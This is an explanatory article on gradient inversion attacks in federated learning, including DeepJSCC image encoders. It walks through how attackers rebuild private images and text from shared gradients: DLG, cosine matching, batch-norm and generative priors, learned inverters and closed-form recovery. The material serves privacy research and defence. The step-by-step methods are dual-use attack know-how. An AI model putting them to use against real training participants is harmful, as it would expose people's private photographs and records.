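# Gradient leakage from collaboratively trained neural encoders: how dummy inputs and outputs reconstruct private training data

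## What is shared when several parties train one encoder, and who can see it?

Gradient leakage, also called gradient inversion, is the reconstruction of private training data from the gradients that several parties exchange while training one neural network together. This joint training, usually called federated learning, lets hospitals or phone users contribute to a model without handing over their records or photographs. Someone who observes the gradients can sometimes recover the data anyway, by adjusting an invented training example until it yields the same gradients. Most research on the attack concerns classifiers, which sort images into categories. Far fewer studies concern deep joint source-channel coding (DeepJSCC), which sends images over a noisy radio channel using a neural network that learns to reproduce its input.

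### Gradients and training rounds

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Its loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output on some examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Training repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient entry, and each step lowers the loss slightly.

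Federated learning got its name from a group at Google, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A round of their procedure begins when a central server picks some of the parties at random and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Each party computes something from its own data and returns the result. The server averages the results, giving more weight to parties with more examples, and starts the next round from the new model. In the simplest version, FedSGD, party $k$ returns the gradient $g_k$ of the loss over its local data, and the server takes one step:

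$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate (the step size), $n_k$ is the number of examples that party $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total.

A party could instead take the step itself and return the new weights, $w_t - \eta g_k$. The server knows $w_t$ and $\eta$, so it can recover $g_k$ exactly by subtracting the new weights from $w_t$ and dividing by $\eta$. For a one-step update, uploading the weights therefore reveals the same information as uploading the gradient. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (Meng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless states that uploading gradients can effectively protect privacy, while uploading unencrypted parameters raises the risk of a breach. The same survey later describes how an attacker steals training data from gradients.

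McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will usually contain much less. This upper limit still allows an update to contain nearly all of that information. They note in a footnote that if a model's input only records which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They thought the sum of many gradients from a dense image network would be harder to attack, but that an attack was still possible.

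### One gradient or many local steps

Sending a gradient after every step takes a long time because neural networks have millions of parameters and phones have slow uplinks. McMahan and colleagues therefore proposed FedAvg, in which each party takes many steps on its own data before uploading anything. A party that makes $E$ passes over $n_k$ examples in batches of $B$ takes $En_k/B$ local steps, so 20 passes over 600 images in batches of 50 take 240 steps. In their experiments, FedAvg cut communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

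The observer of such an upload sees something different from a gradient. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NL-SME*, write the relation for $T$ plain local steps, from starting weights $w_0$ to final weights $w_T$, as

$$\frac{w_0 - w_T}{\eta T} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} g_\tau$$

The left side is what the server can compute. The right side is an average of gradients, each taken at a different set of weights and possibly on a different batch of images. The server knows the starting and final weights but none of those in between. With a single gradient, an attacker can check a guessed image by computing its gradient at the known weights $w_0$, and the true image's gradient will match exactly. With a multi-step update, there is generally no single known set of weights at which even the true images would reproduce the observed average, so the attacker has to simulate or approximate the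 hidden steps.

### DeepJSCC from image to image

Ordinary wireless systems compress a picture with an algorithm such as JPEG, then separately add redundancy against noise with an error-correcting code. Claude Shannon proved that separating these stages loses no performance when the blocks of data are infinitely long. In *Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Gündüz, Wigger and colleagues (2024) explain that this result does not hold for short blocks and tight deadlines. They name drone video, virtual-reality headsets and cars that exchange sensor data as cases where designing the stages jointly may be worth the loss of modularity. DeepJSCC, the neural version of this joint design, belongs to the wider field of semantic communication, which sends learned features instead of an exact copy of the bits.

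The standard pipeline comes from Bourtsoulatze, Burth Kurka and Gündüz (2018), in *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission*. An encoder, built from convolutional layers, takes an image $x$ of $n$ numbers and produces a shorter list $\tilde z$ of $k$ complex numbers. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels $n$ is 3,072, and at a compression ratio of one sixth $k$ is 512. The next layer rescales this list to the power the transmitter may use:

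$$z = \sqrt{kP}\,\frac{\tilde z}{\lVert \tilde z \rVert}$$

Here $P$ is the permitted average power per symbol. Without this layer, the encoder could make any noise negligible by making its output very large. The result $z$ is the latent vector sent over the air.

The channel then corrupts the vector. The simpler model adds random Gaussian noise, $\hat z = z + \nu$, and the fading model also multiplies the whole vector by a random gain, $\hat z = hz + \nu$. The signal-to-noise ratio is given in decibels. At 0 dB the signal and noise are equally powerful, and at 20 dB the signal is a hundred times as powerful as the noise. A decoder, roughly the encoder in reverse, turns $\hat z$ into an estimate $\hat x$ of the original image. During training the channel is simulated as a differentiable layer with no parameters, so one gradient calculation runs back from the decoder through the channel into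 the encoder.

The loss is the mean squared error between input and output, averaged over $N$ images:

$$\mathcal L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{n}\lVert x_i - \hat x_i\rVert^2$$

The images need no labels, because each one serves as its own target. The noisy channel inside the model carries latent vectors, while the gradients reach the server over a separate link as ordinary data.

### Why users would train it together

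A DeepJSCC model works well on the kind of image it was trained on. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Domain Federated Semantic Communication with Global Representation Alignment and Domain-Aware Aggregation*, trained one on cartoons and then gave it photographs and paintings, and the reconstructions contained coloured noise. A user whose own pictures are all of one type therefore has good reason to want a model that has also learned from other people's. Trained encoders also become outdated. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Aware Adaptive Semantic Codec Update Strategy for Dynamic Semantic Communications*, list weather, changing tasks and user behaviour among the causes, and note that sending raw new data to a server for retraining uses up the scarce bandwidth the system was meant to save. Training therefore tends to be repeated, which produces new gradients each time.

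Users with little data stand to gain most from joint training. In *Federated Learning for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channels*, Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2026) paired a sender holding 1,000 training images with one holding 50,000. In one setting, the receiver's accuracy at classifying images from the sender with less data rose from 0.39 to 0.74. When both senders had 50,000 images, joint training over a shared channel left reconstruction quality slightly below what a single sender achieved alone. Each sender in their system uploads all of its encoder except the last layer, and the decoder stays at the receiver. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, every party trains the encoder and decoder together and uploads both.

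In communication systems, another reason to train jointly is that the sender's encoder and the receiver's decoder have to be compatible. Pannacci, Fiorellino and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Channel Equalization Strategies for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, trained two DeepJSCC models that differed only in their random seed and connected the encoder of one to the decoder of the other. The receiver could not recover meaningful images. Joint training is one solution but probably not the only one, since a small translation network of 12,833 parameters, fitted on example pairs that both sides could see, restored much of the quality.

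Random seeds also matter in federated averaging. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two networks with different random starting points gives a bad model, while averaging two that began from the same point works surprisingly well. Every party in a round therefore starts from identical weights, which the server has because it sent them out.

### Who can observe the gradients

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, states that the basic scheme carries no formal guarantee of privacy. It distinguishes an honest-but-curious server, which inspects every message it receives but does not tamper with training, from a malicious server, which also tampers with it. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025), most deployed systems assume an honest-but-curious server.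 Most work on gradient leakage makes the same assumption.

A server that follows the training protocol still has the architecture, the current weights and the loss, because it coordinates the training. Xia and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the number of local images, their dimensions, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of local steps, but not the order of the batches. They also make the stronger assumption that the attacker knows the images' class labels.

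A malicious server can change the model's architecture or weights so that individual training examples stand out in the update a client returns. According to *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026), this extracts data far more effectively than passive observation, but clients who inspect the model they receive may notice the change. Tampering and passive observation require different precautions, and a successful attack on a modified model is not evidence that an unmodified one is vulnerable.

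An eavesdropper on the link to the server may also see what is shared. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) assumes an attacker who either corrupts the server or listens in on this link, and who in both cases knows the model structure, the current weights and the gradient. This assumption is plausible for an eavesdropper on an unprotected link, because the server sends the weights over the same link. Encrypting the link shuts out the eavesdropper but not the server, which holds the key.

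Participants normally see only the averaged model returned each round. If there are only two, a party that knows the weighting can subtract its own contribution from the average to obtain the other's update. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot affected by this kind of concern, in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the shared weights might allow one participant's private information to be reconstructed, though not easily, and the project was not extended. The regulator has since softened its stance. The pilot used tabular records, so it provides no direct evidence about images.

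Some schemes have no server. In the networks that *Communication-efficient Decentralized Local SGD over Undirected Networks* (2020) considers, a node exchanges information only with the nodes directly connected to it, so these neighbours receive what a server otherwise would. A neighbour may know somewhat less than a server, however. If the node also averages with others that the neighbour can't observe, the neighbour doesn't know exactly which weights the node's next round of local steps started from.

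Two other attacks are easy to confuse with gradient leakage. In semantic eavesdropping, as Meng and colleagues use the term, an attacker intercepts the latent vector during wireless transmission and tries to decode the image being sent, which need not be a training image. In membership inference, an attacker tries only to determine whether a particular record was used in training. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists membership inference among the privacy risks of federated training.

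### How to score a reconstruction

Studies of DeepJSCC and studies of gradient leakage use the same scores, but a high score for the receiver's image means that the system works, while one for the attacker's image means that privacy has failed.

Mean squared error (MSE), already met as the training loss, is the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts it on a logarithmic scale:

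$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value. With pixels between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 dB and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30 dB. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares summary statistics of the two images. In the version that Sagduyu and colleagues use, it is the product of two fractions, the first comparing brightness and the second comparing pattern:

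$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2m\hat m + C_1}{m^2 + \hat m^2 + C_1} \times \frac{2c + C_2}{v + \hat v + C_2}$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the original's pixel values, $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are those of the reconstruction, and $c$ is the covariance between the two images. The constants $C_1 = 10^{-4}$ and $C_2 = 9\times10^{-4}$ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

PSNR and SSIM can rank the same two systems differently. In one of the visual comparisons by Bourtsoulatze and colleagues, DeepJSCC had a lower PSNR than a conventional system using JPEG2000 compression but a consistently higher SSIM.

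PSNR and SSIM both average over the whole picture, and neither measures whether a person can be identified. An attacker might recover a photograph perfectly except for the face, which comes out as a flat patch of the right average brightness. If the photograph has mean brightness 0.5 and variance 0.05, and the face fills one per cent of the area with a pixel standard deviation of 0.2, the MSE is $0.01 \times 0.2^2 = 0.0004$. That gives a PSNR of 34 dB and an SSIM of about 0.996, although the person can no longer be recognised. Brightening every pixel of the original by 0.1 gives a lower PSNR of 20 dB and an SSIM of about 0.984, yet anyone who knows the person will recognise them. Many implementations compute SSIM in small windows and average the results, which also dilutes the effect of a small face. Showing that an attack has exposed somebody requires a direct test, such as asking people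 or a face-recognition system to pick the right individual from the reconstruction.

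## How do dummy inputs and outputs reconstruct the private data?

An observer who knows the current weights can compute the gradient that a dummy image and target produce and compare it with a party's gradient. If the two gradients differ, the observer can use calculus to find how to change the dummy image and target to shrink the difference. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) built an attack called DLG on this idea in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. Valadi and colleagues observe that its core objective has stayed essentially the same since. Later attacks mostly differ in what they add to it, above all their assumptions about how images look.

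### The 2019 algorithm

The attack runs as a loop:

1. Draw a dummy input $x'$ and a dummy output $y'$ at random from a normal distribution. At this point the dummy image is pure static.
2. Run $x'$ forward through the network at the known weights $W$, compute the loss against $y'$, and run backward to get the dummy gradient $\nabla W'$.
3. Compute the squared distance $D = \lVert \nabla W' - \nabla W \rVert^2$ to the observed gradient $\nabla W$.
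4. Move $x'$ and $y'$ a small step in the direction that reduces $D$, and leave $W$ alone.
5. Go back to step 2.

Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the data move. Written as one objective, with $F$ for the network and $\ell$ for the loss, the attacker looks for

$$\arg\min_{x',\,y'} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell(F(x';W),\,y')}{\partial W} - \nabla W \right\rVert^2$$

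For a classifier, $y'$ is a list of scores, one per class, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. Later attacks usually treat the label as known, because an attacker can often infer it from the gradient of the last layer.

A model with two parameters illustrates the method. Its prediction is $wx + b$ and its loss is half the squared error. With current weights $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, the prediction equals the input, so the gradient is $\big((x-y)\,x,\; x-y\big)$. A party with private input 2 and target 1 sends the gradient $(2, 1)$. An attacker who starts from $x' = 1$ and $y' = 0.5$ gets the gradient $(0.5, 0.5)$, whose squared distance from the observed one is 2.5. One step of gradient descent with step size 0.05 moves the dummy pair to $(1.275, 0.3)$ and cuts the squared distance to about 0.57. This step moves the dummy output away from its true value of 1, but several hundred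 more steps bring the pair to $(2, 1)$, the only input and target that produce the observed gradient.

### Why the network has to be smooth

To decide how to move the dummy input, the attacker differentiates $D$ with respect to $x'$:

$$\nabla_{x'} D = 2\left(\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial W\,\partial x'}\right)^{\!\top} (\nabla W' - \nabla W)$$

The dummy gradient is a first derivative of the loss, so its rate of change is a second derivative. The attack requires this second derivative to exist and works best if the derivative varies gradually.

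Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A ReLU's slope is therefore 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs, and the weight gradient includes this slope as a factor. When a small change to the dummy image switches a unit on, the dummy gradient can jump, and the derivatives just before the switch don't predict the jump. A sigmoid unit has an S-shaped response whose slope changes smoothly everywhere, so Zhu and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in their test network with sigmoids.

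Their optimiser, L-BFGS, made the requirement stricter because it estimates the curvature of the function it minimises from changes in its slope between steps. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues pointed out in *Inverting Gradients* (2020) that the curvature of $D$ involves third derivatives of the loss, and that the higher derivatives of a ReLU network are discontinuous.

Zhu and colleagues gave the same reason for also removing their network's strides, which make a convolutional layer skip positions as it moves across the image. But a convolution with strides is still linear and therefore smooth, so removing them probably helped for another reason, such as leaving more spatial detail in each layer's output.

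### What the 2019 experiments found

The main image experiments used ResNet-56, a deep image classifier, with these two modifications and randomly initialised weights. Zhu and colleagues ran L-BFGS for 1,200 iterations on images of handwritten digits, photographed house numbers, small photographs of objects, and faces, each from a separate collection. Digits on a plain background were the easiest to recover, and faces took more iterations. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared error stayed below 0.03 on all four collections, while the error of an earlier attack exceeded 0.2. The earlier attack used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images from random numbers, and it required the class label. On house numbers, it produced a recognisable 9 that was not the 9 in the training image.

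An error of 0.03 corresponds to a PSNR of only about 15 dB, so the bound alone doesn't establish the pixel-accurate recovery that Zhu and colleagues describe. Their pictures are better evidence, since the recovered images look almost identical to the originals apart from a few stray pixels.

Researchers dispute how far the result extends to deep networks. Geiping and colleagues say that the 2019 work succeeded on a four-layer network with sigmoids, no strides and random weights, but offers no tangible results for deeper ones. Valadi and colleagues note that the public code targeted a small network of the LeNet family. Zhu and colleagues wrote that the attack can happen at any time during training, but they tested it only on untrained networks.

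The same loop works on text after one adjustment. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't gradually change one into another. Zhu and colleagues instead optimised the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside BERT, a language model they trained to fill in missing words. They then replaced each embedding with the nearest one in the model's vocabulary. They tested this on three sentences from a machine-learning conference's website, starting from strings of unrelated word fragments. By iteration 20, the phrase "annual conference" had appeared in one reconstruction, and by iteration 30 all three were close to the original wording, with a few errors caused by the way BERT splits words.

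The average gradient of a batch does not depend on the order of its images, so a batch of $N$ images has $N!$ equally good solutions, or 40,320 for a batch of eight. Zhu and colleagues found that updating the whole dummy batch together converged too slowly, and suspected that the optimiser was being pulled towards several orderings at once. They therefore updated one dummy image per step and cycled through the batch, which gave fast and stable convergence. Even so, the attack worked only for batches of up to eight images and resolutions up to 64 by 64 pixels.

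### Matching the direction and preferring smooth images

Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack that would work on ordinary ReLU networks, including trained ones. They replaced the squared distance with the cosine distance and added a penalty for rough images:

$$\arg\min_{x' \in [0,1]^n} \; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla W',\, \nabla W\rangle}{\lVert \nabla W'\rVert\, \lVert \nabla W\rVert} \;+\; \alpha\, \mathrm{TV}(x')$$

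The first part depends only on the angle between the two gradients. Geiping and colleagues argue that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the network already fits the example, while its direction carries the information about the example. Gradients are much shorter in a trained network, but this does not affect the cosine distance. The total variation term, $\mathrm{TV}$, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so the penalty steers the search away from noisy images.

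They also replaced L-BFGS with Adam, a standard training method that needs no estimate of curvature, and gave it only the sign of each pixel's gradient. They allowed up to 24,000 iterations, each taking about twice as much computation as an ordinary training step. To compare the two attacks, they reconstructed 100 small photographs one at a time. They gave the older attack 16 fresh starts because it often failed from a bad starting point. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels.

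| Network under attack | Squared distance with L-BFGS | Cosine distance with total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Small smooth network, untrained | 46.25 | 18.00 |
| Small smooth network, trained | 13.24 | 18.08 |
| ResNet, untrained | 10.29 | 19.83 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.90 | 13.95 |

The 2019 attack recovers images almost perfectly on the kind of network it was designed for, while the newer attack does much worse there. One likely reason is that the true image is somewhat rough, so the penalty moves the search away from it even when the gradients match. On the other three networks, the newer attack does better by 5 to 10 dB. The comparison changes the distance, the penalty and the optimiser together, so it doesn't show which of them matters most. It may not be the cosine distance, since a later team working on larger images got better results with the squared distance.

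Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, put both attacks into one formula. After seeing a gradient $g$, the best guess is the image with the highest probability given $g$, and Bayes' rule splits this into two parts:

$$\arg\max_{x}\; \log p(g \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first part measures how well the image explains the gradient. The second, the prior, measures how plausible the image is before the gradient is seen. If the party adds Gaussian noise to the gradient, the first part becomes the negative squared distance, up to constants. A uniform prior, under which static is as plausible as a portrait, then gives exactly the 2019 objective. Total variation corresponds to a prior that favours smooth images.

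The formula also implies that, without noise, only images that reproduce the gradient exactly have nonzero probability, and the prior determines their relative probabilities. If there is only one such image, a perfect optimiser would not need a prior.

### Statistics from batch normalisation

Total variation says nothing about what photographs contain. Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021), in *See through Gradients*, took a richer prior from the network under attack. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the features inside the network using their mean and variance over the current batch. The attack, GradInversion, penalises dummy images whose internal features have the wrong statistics:

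$$R_{\mathrm{BN}}(x') = \sum_l \lVert \mu_l(x') - \mu_l \rVert + \lVert \sigma_l^2(x') - \sigma_l^2 \rVert$$

Here $\mu_l(x')$ and $\sigma_l^2(x')$ are the mean and variance of the dummy batch's features at layer $l$, and $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are reference values. The reference values can be averages over the whole training set, which a trained network stores. These averages describe photographs in general, so they act as a true prior. A stronger form of the attack uses the exact statistics of the private batch, which some distributed training systems share along with the gradient. These statistics leak additional information about the private images, so a reconstruction that uses them does not show how much the gradient alone reveals.

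A party may reveal its batch's exact statistics without sending them separately. By default, a layer updates its stored statistics to a blend of 90 per cent old values and 10 per cent values from the current batch. The server sent out the old values, so Valadi and colleagues recover the batch's statistics by subtracting the old share and rescaling what remains.

Yin and colleagues added another term to correct the position of objects. When they repeated the attack from different random starts, each run found the right kind of object but put it in a slightly different place. They ran eight searches together, aligned and averaged the eight images, and penalised each search when its image differed from the average. This penalty, called "group consistency", uses no outside data.

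They then compared how well several methods recover batches of eight 224×224-pixel ImageNet photographs from the gradient of a trained ResNet-50. Besides PSNR, they report LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images in the feature space of a trained network, so a lower score means the images are closer.

| Method | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting noise | 9.96 | 1.351 |
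| DLG, as in Zhu and colleagues | 10.25 | 1.319 |
| Cosine distance and total variation, as in Geiping and colleagues | 11.70 | 0.749 |
| Search among a GAN's images | 10.15 | 0.722 |
| DeepInversion, which uses no private gradient | 10.13 | 0.728 |
| GradInversion with training-set statistics | 11.24 | 0.633 |
| GradInversion with exact batch statistics | 12.93 | 0.484 |

The 2019 attack barely improves on the noise it starts from. GradInversion has the best PSNR and LPIPS only when it has the exact batch statistics. With the training-set averages, it has a better LPIPS than the method of Geiping and colleagues but a lower PSNR.

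### Searching only among realistic images

A stronger prior restricts the search to images that a generative model can produce. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses a GAN whose generator $G$ turns a short code $z$ into an image. The attacker optimises the code instead of the pixels, looking for the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ gives a gradient closest to the observed one. A typical small generator has a code of 100 numbers, while a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, so the attacker has far fewer values to determine.

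A search restricted to the generator's outputs quickly finds a plausible picture and then stalls, because the generator usually cannot reproduce the private image exactly. Jeon and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which they keep the code fixed and adjust the generator's weights separately for each image to improve the gradient match. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, in batches of four, pixel search with total variation reached 13.78 dB, searching over codes reached 14.27 dB, and the two-stage search reached 15.58 dB. Adding batch-normalisation statistics to pixel search gave 15.52 dB, nearly the same as the two-stage search, and adding them to the two-stage search raised its score to 16.31 dB.

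The attacker needs a generator trained on similar images or, as Jeon and colleagues show, one trained using only the gradients that arrive over many rounds.

Such priors matter more when the attacker sees fewer gradient entries. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) applies this reasoning to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a large network and trains only a small set of added weights. The paper argues that many candidate images fit the few remaining gradients, and that a generator narrows them down and gives the search a better starting point.

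Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, now do much of what GANs did. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the drawbacks of fine-tuning a diffusion model for an attack, including that fine-tuning depends on data distributed like the target's and lacks pixel-level guidance.

*GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a diffusion model to repair the images that other attacks reconstruct. The attacker takes public images similar to the private ones, computes their gradients on the shared model, and runs an existing attack on those gradients. This produces pairs of damaged reconstructions and originals, about 106,000 in the main experiment. The diffusion model is trained on these pairs and learns to undo the damage that this particular attack causes. The attacker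 then runs the same attack on a victim's gradient and passes the result through the diffusion model.

The underlying attack in the main experiment exploits a fully connected layer whose gradient mixes the features of all images in the batch. It separates the features statistically and builds an image from each set. For batches of 256 ImageNet photographs, the denoiser raised PSNR from 12.35 to 14.78 dB. DreamSim, a distance tuned to human judgements of similarity, improved from 0.60 to 0.44, but LPIPS got worse, from 0.48 to 0.54. Carletti and colleagues conclude from the pictures that LPIPS is the unsuitable measure here. They may be right, but the two perceptual scores moved in opposite directions.

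### Networks that map gradients to images

The attacks described so far solve a new optimisation problem for every victim. In *Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the attacker instead trains a second network in advance to predict images from their gradients. The training data are many public images and their gradients, computed at the shared model's weights. The objective has no term for smoothness or realism, because the network learns such regularities from its training images. For large models, the attacker first shortens the gradients by random hashing so that they fit into memory.

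Three attacks were compared on single photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Against a small LeNet, the mean squared error was 0.022 for the method of Geiping and colleagues, 0.001 for the GAN search of Jeon and colleagues, and 0.004 for the learned inverter. Against a deeper ResNet, the errors were 0.120, 0.062 and 0.018, respectively. The inverter ranked second on the LeNet and first on the ResNet, where direct search was less accurate.

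Wu and colleagues use a generic network as their inverter, with a layout that does not depend on the model under attack. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (Chen and Liu, 2025) bases the inverter's layout on that model. Backpropagation relates each layer's gradient to its input and output, so in principle an attacker can solve for each layer's input, working back from the last layer to the image. The exact solution requires inverting large matrices and is numerically unstable, so Chen and Liu replace each inversion with a small trainable network and train these networks together. Their attacker doesn't need the weights or the labels, but does need a compromised participant to submit known images and collect the gradients.

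On the same kind of photographs and a LeNet, this design reached 20.38 dB, against 19.17 dB for the generic inverter. Once trained, it takes a few thousandths of a second per image, while the direct searches in the same comparison took around half an hour. Those searches scored only about 11 dB, far below the 18 dB that Geiping and colleagues measured for their own attack on a small network and the 46 dB for the 2019 attack on an untrained one. The design's advantage over the generic inverter is therefore more trustworthy than its advantage over the older attacks.

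A learned inverter also depends on the model weights used to compute the gradients it was trained on, and in federated learning these weights change every round. Chen and Liu trained an inverter on gradients from one participant's model and applied it to another's. The error rose from 0.010 to 0.034 after 20 epochs of separate local training on 10,000 images.

### How much of the picture comes from the gradient?

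A prior can help an attacker find an image that the gradient determines, or it can supply detail that the gradient does not determine. Both make the reconstruction sharper, but only the first exposes the private image. Valadi and colleagues object that the two contributions cannot be separated in attacks with learned priors.

Some results clearly indicate that priors help the search. Yin and colleagues added the terms of their objective one at a time and measured the distance between the final images' gradient and the observed one. Gradient matching alone reduced the distance from 8.63 to 4.19. Adding the terms for realistic images reduced it to 3.21, and adding group consistency reduced it to 2.69. A prior that only added plausible detail would not be expected to improve the match. Chen and Liu found a larger effect when they started ordinary gradient matching from their inverter's output.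 This reached 31.25 dB, compared with 20.38 dB for the inverter alone and 11.27 dB for gradient matching from random noise. The gradient evidently contained enough information for an accurate picture, but the search from noise had failed to find it.

Other results also show that priors can supply the content of a reconstruction. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, DeepInversion makes images from the class labels and the statistics stored in the trained network, without using the private gradient. The images show little visible connection to the originals. Yet their LPIPS of 0.728 is slightly better than the 0.749 of the attack by Geiping and colleagues, which does use the gradient (lower is better). Geiping and colleagues' attack has the better PSNR. A good perceptual score can therefore reflect a realistic picture of the right class instead of a recovered image.

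Even an attack with no generative model draws some content from other people's photographs, which the network's weights summarise. When Geiping and colleagues attacked a trained ResNet-152, the reconstructed images drifted towards what is typical of their class. An owl gained large eyes and a capercaillie bluer feathers, while a snake and a gecko each appeared twice. Leakage also varied greatly between images, from two fish that were plainly recognisable to a black swan that yielded almost nothing usable.

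In research on image reconstruction generally, *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines hallucination as meaningful image content that the procedure introduces and the measurement does not support. The hardest cases look plausible and can be identified as wrong only by comparison with the original, and neither PSNR nor LPIPS tests for them directly. GUIDE is vulnerable to this problem because its denoiser runs last, and no later step checks the repaired image against the gradient. If the denoiser gives a blurred face a sharp nose, the nose may come from the public photographs.

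The denoiser still depends on what the underlying attack recovers. When Carletti and colleagues added enough noise to the gradients that this attack produced nothing recognisable, the denoiser did not restore the images, and PSNR fell slightly. In a separate test, they trained the denoiser on one collection of faces and attacked faces from another. DreamSim still improved by 32 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when both came from the same collection, so part of the gain seems to depend on training the denoiser on similar data.

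Wu and colleagues varied the public data more severely by training the inverter on half of ten photograph classes and attacking images from the other half. The error was very high. They then added artificial images to the training data, drawn at random to match only the average frequency content of the available photographs. The error dropped to 0.015, compared with 0.004 for an inverter trained on the same classes as the attacked images. The artificial images contain no animals or vehicles that the inverter could have memorised, so most of what it recovered must have come from the gradient.

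A more direct test is how often a reconstruction's nearest neighbour among the real photographs is its own original. Yin and colleagues found that this happened about 28 per cent of the time in batches of 48, and nearly twice as often for images with unusually large gradients. If the pool was the full ImageNet validation set, which has 50 photographs per class, a method that recovered only the class would succeed about 2 per cent of the time. A useful control for any attack with a strong prior would be to rerun it with the gradient of a different image from the same class and see how much of the score remains.

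The attacker has no original for comparison and can only check that the reconstruction reproduces the observed gradient. A close match does not prove that the reconstruction is correct, because two different inputs can have the same gradient even in a large network, according to work cited by Jeon and colleagues. An attack that solves for the data directly can sometimes do better. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recover images exactly by closed-form calculation and certify each one without the originals. From a single gradient of an honestly trained network, they recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128.

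## Why can a gradient identify the data that produced it?

Iterative gradient matching treats the network as a black box that turns dummy data into gradients. For some layers, an attacker can skip this search and recover the private input exactly with simple algebra. Whether this works depends mainly on the type of layer and how many examples contribute to the gradient.

### Recovering one input by division

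In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input through a weight of its own. The layer computes $z = Wx + b$, where the bias $b$ is a list of adjustable constants, one per output. Let $\delta$ be the error signal, the rate at which the loss changes as each entry of $z$ changes. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \delta x^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \delta$$

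Each row of the weight gradient is the input multiplied by one entry of the error signal, and the matching entry of the bias gradient is that multiplier. Dividing the row by the bias entry gives the input.

A neuron with input $(0.6, 0.2)$ and error signal $-0.2$ has weight gradient $(-0.12, -0.04)$ and bias gradient $-0.2$. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input. The attacker can do this without the weights or the label, using any one neuron whose error signal is non-zero. If the neuron is in the network's first layer, the recovered input is the private image.

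Without a bias, the weight gradient still shows that the first value is three times the second, but not their size or sign. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (Chen and Campbell, 2022) extends the formula to this case. The attacker starts from the known label, works backwards through the later layers to compute the error signal, and divides the weight gradient by it.

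### Why a batch spoils the division

Suppose the party averages the gradient over two examples, and the second has input $(0.2, 0.8)$ and error signal $0.3$. The weight gradient is then $(-0.03, 0.10)$ and the bias gradient is $0.05$. Their ratio is $(-0.6, 2.0)$, which resembles neither input and isn't a valid pair of brightness values. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* gives the general rule: the ratio is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. Here those weights are $-2$ and $3$. Each neuron yields a different mixture because the examples' error signals differ from neuron to neuron.

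*ARES* (2026) counts $k$ such equations for $k$ neurons and $N(k+1)$ unknowns for a batch of $N$, treating each input vector as one unknown and each vector equation as one equation. That count gives more unknowns than equations, but if we count individual numbers instead, the equations can outnumber the unknowns. A layer of 200 neurons that reads 32 by 32 colour images has $200 \times 3{,}073 = 614{,}600$ gradient entries, each giving one equation. A batch of 20 images has 3,072 pixel values and 200 error signals per image, or 65,440 unknowns.

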